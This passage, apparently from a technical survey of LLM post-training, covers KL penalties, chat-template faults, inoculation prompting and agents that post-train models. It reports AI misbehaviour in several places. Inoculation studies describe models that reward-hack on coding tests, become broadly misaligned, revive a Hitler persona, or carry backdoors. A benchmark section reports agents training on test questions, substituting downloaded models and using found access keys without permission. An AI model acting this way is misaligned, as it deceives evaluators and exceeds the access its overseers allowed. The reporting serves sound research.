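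A team may also periodically replace the reference with the current policy during training. Suppose the two-answer policy reaches its optimum at β = 0.5 and the team then resets the reference. The right answer's probability starts the second period at 0.45 and ends it at 0.86. After another reset and a third period, it reaches 0.98. Three periods at β = 0.5 have the same result as one period at β = 0.5/3, because each period multiplies the right answer's weight by the same factor. With resets, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves in one period, but the policy can move much further overall.

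When to reset the reference policy is mostly a matter of judgment. A team that resets too early may lock in bad behavior, because the penalty then pulls the policy towards it. If the team waits too long, the penalty may stop the policy from improving. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids sudden resets by replacing the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy, though someone still has to decide how quickly the average should move.

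### DAPO removes the penalty

Until 2025, the main questions were how large to make the penalty and how to implement it. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it from an openly published system for teaching a model to reason through competition mathematics. The paper argues in one short paragraph that training on human preferences is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it too far from where it started, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to change a great deal, so the restriction "is not necessary".

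It makes sense that a base model that rarely reasons at length is a poor anchor for one that should. But even if a model may need to move far from its base, some kinds of movement could still be harmful. *DAPO* also doesn't report how much removing the penalty contributed. Its results table starts with standard GRPO at 30 percent on a mathematics competition and reaches 50 percent by adding five techniques one at a time, but removing the penalty isn't one of the five.

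*DAPO* did keep another limit, called clipping, which stops rewarding an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a certain proportion since the current round of replies was generated. The limit on increases was 28 percent, so a token with probability 0.01 could rise to 0.0128 in one round. The next round starts from the new value, so after 18 such increases the probability would be about 0.85. Clipping therefore limits how far the model moves in each round, but only a fixed reference can limit the total distance.

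Teams that follow *DAPO* in dropping the penalty don't need to run the reference model over every reply, and they have one fewer setting to tune. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, dropped the penalty and cited *DAPO* for the choice. NVIDIA's ProRL, from the same year, instead kept the penalty for long training runs and periodically reset the reference model.

Shah and colleagues found that a penalty clearly helped in one case, asynchronous training, where some machines generate replies while others update the policy. This saves time, but the policy learns from replies generated by older versions of itself. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle with three degrees of delay and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Every run used the same program to check answers, so an unreliable reward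 can't explain the difference. In their ordinary runs, however, the models did better with smaller β.

Preserving diversity may be another reason to keep some penalty. Suppose a reference policy solves a problem by one correct method 90 percent of the time and by another 10 percent of the time. If the trained policy drops the rarer method entirely, KL(π‖π_ref) is only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, because it averages only over what the policy still writes. KL(π_ref‖π) would be infinite. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes penalties that include this second direction, to stop policies from settling on a few kinds of answer. On this view, *DAPO* was right that the standard penalty suited reasoning poorly, but a different penalty might be better than none.

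### KL and forgetting

A policy that improves at one task may get worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a policy's divergence from the starting model helps predict how much it will forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then tested it on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning preserved the older skills much better for the same gain on the new task, even without a KL penalty.

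Shenfeld and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning works with replies the model already writes. It makes the successful ones more common, which tends to lead to a solution close to the original model. Fine-tuning can pull the model towards whatever its examples contain. A curve based on divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, and 71 percent for the language models.

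To test cause and effect in the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels would move the model least, and fine-tuned on those. This model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from how little the model moved, not from reinforcement learning itself.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. It still found, as earlier work had, that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning.

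These results could support either side of the dispute over the penalty. If reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point anyway, a team may not need a penalty. But if moving away from that point causes forgetting, the team has a reason to limit the movement, or at least measure it. Neither study settles whether adding the usual penalty would reduce forgetting further.

Both studies also measured KL(π_ref‖π), with the starting model as the reference, whereas the usual penalty is on KL(π‖π_ref). Shah and colleagues' models did better on the sciences with K1 in the reward, which suggests that K3 in the loss does not preserve other skills better, even though it pulls in roughly the direction both studies measured. But those science tests may partly reflect skills the models gained from mathematics, not just skills they kept.

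### Checkable and learned rewards in 2026

By 2026, researchers had not agreed on whether to include the KL penalty by default. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as "commonly added" when programs check the answers, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls it optional. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a theoretical paper from October, still includes it in the objective for right-or-wrong rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that training against a reward model typically includes the penalty.

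Chang and colleagues set β to zero for the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, released in September. They also began the coding stage at zero, then used 10⁻⁶ as a "stability guard" after raising the length limit to 128,000 tokens. At that value, a drift of 1,000 nats subtracts 0.001 points from the reward, while passing the tests adds 1 point, so by the formula there is practically no penalty. Because they changed the length limit at the same time, we can't tell from the run whether the guard did anything.

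The web-search stage used a KL penalty of 10⁻³, with the model at the start of that stage as the reference. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12. With the penalty, it rose only to 0.94, and accuracy on held-out questions improved. This is better evidence than the coding stage offers, though Chang and colleagues don't say how accurate the policy was without the penalty. The choice of reference also matters, because resetting it at the start of the stage meant the penalty did not limit how far the policy had moved in earlier stages.

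Mathematics now explains much of this. Practitioners can derive the best policy for a given reward and β, and prove that K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. Those who put K3 in the loss found that it worked before they had a correct explanation of why, as riveters may have done with slightly high heads. Teams still rely mainly on trial runs and on what earlier teams did to choose β, time resets and decide whether to drop the penalty.

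One possible rule is to drop the penalty for checkable tasks and keep it for learned rewards. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the best reason for dropping it for checkable tasks, which is that the policy can't directly manipulate the reward when a program can verify an answer exactly. In the petrol example, a program would give the crisp wrong answer 0, and a lower β would produce more correct replies.

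However, few programs check everything a developer cares about. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that mathematics checkers can misread an answer and usually ignore the reasoning behind it, and that software tests cover only some of what a program should do. A policy can exploit those gaps just as it can exploit a reward model. Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable when the checker is hard to fool, the replies come from a recent version of the policy, and the team also tests for lost skills. Many mathematics runs meet these conditions, but not every task with an automatic reward does.

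There is more reason to use a KL penalty when the reward is learned, though stopping early can also limit over-optimisation. Chang and colleagues give no KL coefficient for Rufus-Air's final stage, which uses a reward model, but they kept the checkpoint from iteration 29. A short run gives the policy less time to learn to exploit the reward model's errors, but a team with a different reward model would have to find its own stopping point.

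## Chat templates and prompts used in training

Before this training can start, a team has to turn its conversations into sequences of tokens, using a fixed layout called a chat template. Most teams also write prompts that they use only during training, such as instructions for a model that grades replies. A team could publish both in a few pages, but small changes to either can affect what a model learns and how well it scores.

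### From a conversation to tokens

A chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, just as a base model does. The template uses special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends and who is speaking. If a user asks whether 91 is prime and the assistant answers, a typical template produces this sequence:

| Position | Piece of the sequence | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the start of the text | no |
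| 2 | marker that opens a turn, with the role "user" | no |
| 3 | Is 91 prime? | no |
| 4 | marker that ends the turn | no |
| 5 | marker that opens a turn, with the role "assistant" | no |
| 6 | No, 91 is 7 × 13. | yes |
| 7 | marker that ends the turn | yes |

In fine-tuning, the loss is

L = −Σ m_t log p_t / Σ m_t

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the token at position t after reading everything before it. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. The model therefore learns to write the answer and then stop, but not to write the user's question.

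When someone uses the finished model, software supplies pieces 1 to 5 and the model writes the rest. If the software leaves out piece 5, the model may add to the user's question instead of answering it, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns.

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B started from the same base model but use different chat templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct's puts markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's labels every speaker. Some templates also add text that the user never sees. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reproduces prompts showing that Dream-7B's template inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant" by default, while LLaDA-8B's adds no system message. Two researchers who both report using no system prompt may therefore have given their models different inputs.

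### Faults that raise no error

A common fault is a doubled start marker. The software writes the conversation out as text, including a start marker, and the tokenizer then adds another when it turns the text into numbers. *Special tokens inconsistency*, a user's report about the model Aya-23-8B, traces the fault to these two steps. irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, reports that a popular fine-tuning program has the same setting. Nothing crashes, but the model gets an opening that may never have appeared in its training. Doing both steps in one call avoids the problem.

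Masking the end marker does more obvious damage. Training software pads short examples with a filler token to make all the examples in a batch the same length, and it leaves the filler out of the loss. Some base models have no filler token, so programmers reuse the end marker. If the code then masks every copy of that token, it also masks the real end marker in piece 7. The model learns to write good answers but gets no training in when to stop. After "No, 91 is 7 × 13." it may go on to invent another question from the user and answer that too. If it had a 5 percent chance of stopping after each sentence, its replies would average 20 sentences. The loss would still fall normally during training, because it doesn't include the end marker.

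A reply can also run on because the model writes one end marker while the software is set to stop at another. In that case the training worked and only a setting is wrong. A programmer can tell the two faults apart by checking whether the raw output contains an end marker. The tool in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* copies a template from one model to another and sets the same end marker in the tokenizer and the model.

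The template may also differ between training and use in ways that aren't visible in the text. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares the fine-tuning program Axolotl with the standard Hugging Face template. Axolotl converts each piece of text to tokens separately and then joins the tokens, whereas the template joins the text first, so the same opening bracket became token 518 in one and token 29961 in the other. Both tokens print as a bracket, so a programmer has to compare the numbers to find the mismatch.

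Hugging Face's software raises an error if a programmer asks it to start a new assistant turn and continue the previous one at the same time, or tries to start the reply in a field that the template doesn't use. But it raises no error if a programmer supplies the opening words of a reasoning model's final answer. The template then closes the reasoning section before the model has written anything in it, so the model answers without reasoning first.

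Teams can write checks that turn silent faults into errors. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained four sizes of one model family as sellers. The prompt that opens the assistant's turn was 10 tokens long for the two smaller sizes and 14 for the others. The researchers kept each model's own template because another model's template would have given some of them a prefix they had never seen in training. Their program worked out the markers from each tokenizer and had to reproduce a test conversation correctly before training could begin.

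### How much the format changes a score

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested how models respond to changes in a prompt's layout that don't change its meaning. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were sensitive too. A format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

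Chat templates can have effects nearly as large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model, learned by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), its system prompt required a set format for the reasoning, and the rewards depended on both accuracy and format. Many teams then tried to reproduce the result with Qwen2.5 base models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked how those base models responded to different prompts before any reinforcement learning. They gave two Qwen2.5-Math models five mathematics tests in four formats. The average scores, in percent, were:

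| Format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Both Qwen models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues couldn't inspect Qwen's pretraining data, but they suspect its developers had included questions joined directly to their answers, which would have taught the models to follow a bare question with an answer. As expected, Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more of the questions with a suitable template than without one.

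Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with each template. With a suitable set of questions, all the versions reached about 40 percent. A team that used the R1 template would have seen a gain of 32 points, but about 25 of those only restored what the model could already do without the template. To interpret such a gain, readers need to know which template was used to measure the starting score.

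The native template can still lower scores. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it reduced mathematics accuracy on all six models tested. Each model answered the same 200 questions with the same worked example. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's own template with Alpaca, a plain layout from an early instruction dataset. On one group of tasks, Alpaca scored 0.31 and the native template 0.21. On another group they were almost level, at 0.34 and 0.35, because losses on some kinds of task cancelled out gains on others.

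These results seem to contradict the usual advice, such as the warning in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that a wrong or missing template makes a model significantly worse. This may be because a chat template encourages conversational replies, while many tests require an answer in an exact form. The largest losses in *CaLLM* were on tasks with structured output, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The native template is still the sensible default for an assistant that people will talk to. Benchmark reports need to state which template was used, if any, especially since templates are optional in common testing software, as *chat templates*, a guide to lm-evaluation-harness, shows.

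Templates also affect what models write about themselves. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that adding the template made models disclaim being a person more often and describe experiences less often. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations reproduced the extra disclaimers without the template. A researcher who interviews a model only through its template is therefore partly measuring the template's effect.

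### System prompts, grading prompts and principles

In training, teams use a system prompt to instruct the policy how to behave, as DeepSeek did, and a grading prompt to instruct another model how to score the policy's replies. Either prompt can include written principles that describe the behaviour the developer wants. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model used such principles to criticise and revise its own replies, and later to choose between pairs of replies.

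A grading prompt is effectively part of the reward. Suppose one prompt reads "give 1 if the final figure is €56.70, otherwise 0", and another reads "rate how helpful this reply is from 0 to 10". The wrong but confident "€65.70" from the petrol example gets 0 under the first and might get 7 under the second, even if the training code is correct. Chang and colleagues made a similar mistake when they tried optional criteria for Rufus-Air.

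A team that publishes only its settings and the name of its grading model leaves out much of what determines the reward, including the grading prompt. Publishing the prompt would help, but others would still need the same version of the grading model, since another version could rate different answers as "helpful."

If a policy learns to be careful only when a system prompt tells it to, it may be less careful when that prompt is removed after training. Teams normally try to avoid this by making training resemble use, but inoculation prompting deliberately makes them differ by training with a prompt that is later removed.

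### Asking for unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training data explicitly telling the model to show an unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model. Two groups described the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

In a harmless first example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half had that prompt, the model learned to answer in French.

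In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model harmful much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this spread in three datasets, though the inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The prompt only had to mention "an unusual token", so a developer would not need to know the trigger.

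Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. In a simple model with two possible answers, each training example raises the score of the demonstrated answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a model would answer in Spanish 1 percent of the time, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If the prompt raises that probability to 95 percent, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Because the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training puts little pressure on the model's general behaviour to change.

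Their other experiments partly support this. Prompts that did not describe the unwanted behaviour gave little protection, even when the wording was otherwise similar. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then used "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the inoculation. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction, but the Alice prompt was weaker, and they could not explain the difference.

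In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on code that passes only the visible tests, agreement with users' wrong answers, toxic replies, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, usually with little loss of useful skill. In the coding setting, every training example was a cheat, yet with two of the four prompts the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training.

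They also proposed choosing the prompt by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. The correlation between the amount of unwanted behaviour a prompt produced and later protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in protection. The rule failed for one base model because none of the prompts made it cheat before training.

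The wording still matters in ways that nobody can predict well. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The instruction harmed skills less in the user's message than in the system message. Inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked. Anthropic reports in its post about this work that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

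### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both October papers used only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could cheat on, a study described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models that learned to cheat, known as reward hacking, also became misaligned in other settings. Safety training on ordinary chats removed this misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic began using this method for its production models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites the company's risk reports on the method's use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos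 Preview.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character. A model that cheats may then behave like a bad character in general. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat without taking on that role.

Independent attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, with five runs per condition. The inoculated models cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny cite Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

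Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then produced text approving of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. The documents apparently changed what the model wrote about cheating but did not break the association between cheating and bad character, whereas an instruction present during training did.

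### Removed or only hidden?

A serious objection to inoculation is that the model may learn to misbehave only when something in its context resembles the training prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found this pattern in two Qwen models, which cheated almost all the time with the training prompt and hardly ever without it, a good result if the prompt never appears again after training.

Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts can also bring the behaviour back. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that normally made it adopt a Hitler persona, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, nine of ten training runs suppressed the persona. With the prompt, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. Models from some runs did so even when the prompt was "Never adopt any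 unexpected characters".

This was a harsher test than Anthropic's training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from replies it wrote with the inoculation prompt in its context. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own replies. With the original prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's replies. It gave none with the related prompts they tried. Training on a model's own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek's training data reduced the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

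The conditions at Anthropic probably make hidden misbehaviour less common, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning. A clean result with no prompt is weak evidence, so a developer who relies on inoculation should test the model with the training prompt, its opposite and loosely related prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the prompt's content. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt that is later removed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and Wichers both found that irrelevant prompts did much worse. A fair experiment therefore needs an irrelevant prompt as a control.

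Fixing the cheatable tasks would be better than inoculation where a team can do it. Jose and Stastny's models did not become misaligned when trained on a repaired version of the same tasks. Inoculation is most useful when a team knows what kind of cheating to expect but cannot find every task that allows it. It helps much less against a behaviour nobody has thought to describe.

### Conventions with reasons and conventions without

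Some template conventions have clear reasons. A model needs an end marker to stop and role markers to tell a user's words from its own. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains a less obvious convention. Reasoning takes up space in a long conversation, but a model may still need its earlier reasoning while using tools. Qwen-3's template therefore finds the latest real user message, ignoring tool results, to determine which reasoning to keep.

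The exact spelling of a marker is mostly arbitrary before training, but it matters a great deal afterwards because the model has learned to respond to that marker and not to another. Similarly, a riveting shop that had bought 100° cutters needed 100° rivets, regardless of who had chosen the angle or why. The negotiation researchers therefore had a good reason to keep each model's template, even if its designers had included the extra four tokens arbitrarily.

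"You are a helpful assistant" is harder to justify. It may help, but none of the work described here tests it against a blank system message, and software often inserts it by default. A team could test whether it helps by training two otherwise identical models, one with the sentence and one without, and evaluating each with and without it. If the sentence helps only the model trained with it, it helps because that model is familiar with it.

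The wording of inoculation prompts has measured effects that nobody can fully explain. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" prevented nearly all the emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that mentioned only being "evil" prevented somewhat less. A team can copy the better word, but it has no rule for choosing a word for the next unwanted behaviour.

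## How recipes pass between laboratories

A team that wants another laboratory's recipe can read its papers, run its code, train on its model's answers or hire someone who worked there. In *The TEA Set*, the classic study of how know-how travels between laboratories, Collins (1974) followed several laboratories that were trying to build the same new laser. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone.

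### A laser that nobody built from papers

The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at about atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The designers avoided this by firing very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 and announced it two years later, when the design was no longer classified. The device was not large, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

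In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited five laboratories in North America. The case suited him because he could judge whether a laboratory had learned the technique simply by whether its laser worked.

Several groups had tried to build the laser from articles, preprints and internal reports, and all had failed. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Four of the 12 links Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period. He did not claim that learning from papers was impossible, since a laboratory might always reinvent the laser. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he added that nobody had succeeded with help from a middleman who had not built the laser.

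Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proved you had done something but was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts also answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask did not get the information they needed.

Other gaps existed because the builders did not understand their own lasers. One developer had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought was unimportant. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

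A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of laser electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, while a second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. The latter two lasers both worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

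Only some of what the papers lacked was tacit in the strict sense. The belief about precision was unwritten and wrong, and one telephone call to the right person would have corrected it. Nobody could have written down that the inductance was important before somebody noticed it. Collins showed that the written sources of the time were not enough, which doesn't prove that no written source ever could be. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Even then, one laboratory began by ringing the authors to check the tolerances.

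The same problem can affect measurements. Collins (2001) attributed at least some of the delay in repeating a measurement on sapphire crystals to the tacit knowledge needed to take the measurement.

### What would count as the same finding?

An equivalent study of post-training would need several competent teams to try to reproduce one published recipe, each with the same base model and enough computing power. The result would match Collins's if the teams with only the documents failed and the teams that had also talked to the original team, or hired from it, succeeded.

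The researchers would then have to give the failing teams the original data and configuration files. If that fixed the problem, the missing knowledge had only been kept secret. Nobody could run this check for the laser, because no file could contain the whole device. Agreeing on what counts as success is harder. A reproduced model might match the original in mathematics but be much worse at deciding what to refuse, and a team that tested only mathematics would report success.

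### What people carry

A researcher who changes jobs can bring a memory of failed runs and a sense of which problems matter, neither of which appears in a configuration file. She may also know her former employer's current data mixture. Trade-secret law usually lets employees use the general skill they have built up, but it protects information that a company has kept confidential, such as a data mixture.

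That line is hard to draw in post-training. A file listing the proportions of the training data is clearly information, and a court can order someone to return it. But suppose the researcher remembers that a certain collection of prompts made a model worse at coding, and never suggests it in her new job. American law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, but it would be difficult to show that she had used it, since she only left something out, and a court could not easily order her to try the prompts again.

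Recipes may also pass through data contractors. A company that recruits raters for several laboratories could carry one client's standards to another, even if it keeps every written guideline confidential, because the same people may work for both. If part of the standard is collective, as the food-safety inspectors' disagreements suggested, raters would learn it better by working together than by reading the guidelines.

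### Reports, software and guides

Technical reports vary widely in how much they disclose. For Rufus-Air, Amazon published the share of each kind of fine-tuning data, the KL coefficient for several stages, and how it built its prompts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and described it only as having received supervised training with data relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. That description was enough for the experiment, but nobody could begin to reproduce the training from it.

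Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Athanor* that even detailed reports usually describe the recipe a team ended with and not the search that led to it. A reader therefore can't tell whether the team tried a particular alternative.

Shared software carries much more detail than a report, because a program can't run until every setting has a value. It also passes on decisions that its users don't know were made. When Tang and Munos found that the KL term in GRPO's loss had the wrong gradient, they were worried about open-source libraries and later papers that had copied it. A team that accepts a library's defaults adopts part of someone else's recipe, including any mistakes, and its own report may not mention those defaults.

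Guides written by practitioners do explain reasons. The best known is Nathan Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert was also the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, so his readers are learning directly from a practitioner. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the accompanying course, explains that developers use benchmark scores to choose data mixtures, settings and which checkpoint to release. This is probably accurate and helps students choose between options, but they still have to find out what to try next when scores fall, or whether a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful.

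### Training on another model's answers

A laboratory can also copy a recipe's results without using the recipe. In distillation, a team collects a stronger model's replies and trains its own model to imitate them. Qwen's developers built their small Qwen3 models this way from their larger ones. Zhou and colleagues note that stronger models also produced much of the public training data.

A distilled model can work well even if its developer knows very little about how the original team trained the teacher. The TEA laser could not be copied this way, since studying the beam would not have told anyone how to shape the electrodes. A distilled model's developer, though, gets the teacher's behaviour without the reasons for it. If the teacher declines a certain kind of medical question, the student may learn to decline it too. The developer can't tell from the replies whether the original team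 wanted that, whether its raters happened to prefer caution, or whether it was an accident of the data.

A laboratory might be able to recover some of the reasons. In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote better replies to pupils when it used a guide drawn from expert tutors' behaviour than when it used the experts' own account. Doing something similar with a teacher model's replies would give a laboratory a plausible account of the pattern, though not necessarily the one the developers had in mind.

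### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

The 2025 attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 come closest to a real test. DeepSeek released the model's weights and a paper in January, but not the training data or code. The paper described the learning algorithm, GRPO, the accuracy and format rewards, and the prompt template.

About eight weeks later, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, with their code and data. Although this strong team had DeepSeek's paper, it got 30 percent from standard GRPO, well below the 47 percent DeepSeek reported from the same base model. It passed 47 percent only after running its own experiments and adding five techniques.

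Unlike Collins's laboratories, the DAPO team reached the goal without any published sign of help from the original builders. It worked out five techniques of its own, and the score does not show whether DeepSeek had used the same ones. The team also had enough computing power to rerun the experiment after each change, without which a smaller laboratory might have been stuck at 30 percent.

Some other apparent reproductions were less impressive than they looked. Liu and colleagues showed that most of the gain from training a small Qwen model with DeepSeek's template only made up for the harm the template had done. It would have been hard to mistake this kind of improvement for success when building a laser.

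### Agents as newcomers to the craft

AI agents are language models that can run programs and work through long tasks by themselves. They offer another way to test what written sources can teach, because they have learned from many papers but have never worked beside an experienced researcher.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agents received no starter code, training data or settings. They worked with four small base models and seven tests, or 28 combinations in all. The overall score is a weighted average, with each test's weight proportional to

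1 / (score of the developer's own model − score of the base model)

A test counts more when official post-training raises its score less. Official post-training adds about 84 points in function calling, where the model has to write an exact command for a piece of software, and about 28 in competition mathematics, so the mathematics test has about three times the weight.

On *PostTrainBench* in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, compared with 51.1 for the developers' own post-trained models. The base models scored 7.5 without examples in the prompt and 18.1 with a few worked examples, so much of the agent's gain over them could have come from learning the format. The ICML version of the paper reports 27.9 for the best agent.

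*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports much higher scores. The table shows the overall results and four of the seven tests, in percent.

| Who did the post-training | Function calling | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Creative writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (base models) | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 75.9 | 41.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 23.2 |
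| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 94.4 | 69.5 | 7.5 | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 11.4 | 34.7 | 39.0 |
| the models' own developers | 85.0 | 87.0 | 29.2 | 70.2 | 51.1 |

In eight months, the best result rose from closing 36 percent of the gap between the base models and the official ones to 72 percent. The agents beat the developers at function calling, but their job was easier because each agent trained its model for a single test, whereas a developer's model also has to chat, write code and refuse harmful requests. In creative writing, the best agent in the table got half the official score. This may be partly because preferences about writing are among the harder ones to put into words, though the agents also had very little computing time, ten hours on one processor.

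*TrainExplorer* gives some evidence on what agents gain from reading. Left alone, an agent tends to choose a familiar method at the start and then adjust its details. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists candidate methods before any training starts. The system then changes one component of the recipe at a time to identify what caused each change in the score. It switched strategy in 37.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule about changing one component.

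The papers therefore helped mainly by giving the agent a list of things to try. Like the DAPO team, the agent still had to run experiments to find out which ones worked on its model.

Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. When a judge model detected training on the test or a substituted model, the run received the base model's score.

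### Four agents and 104 hours

Agents given far more computing power have matched one official model. Zhou and colleagues, at ByteDance and three universities, gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight graphics processors each and asked them to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a good general model. The agents could share results and build on one another's checkpoints. They received no research advice and could not call a stronger model to generate training data.

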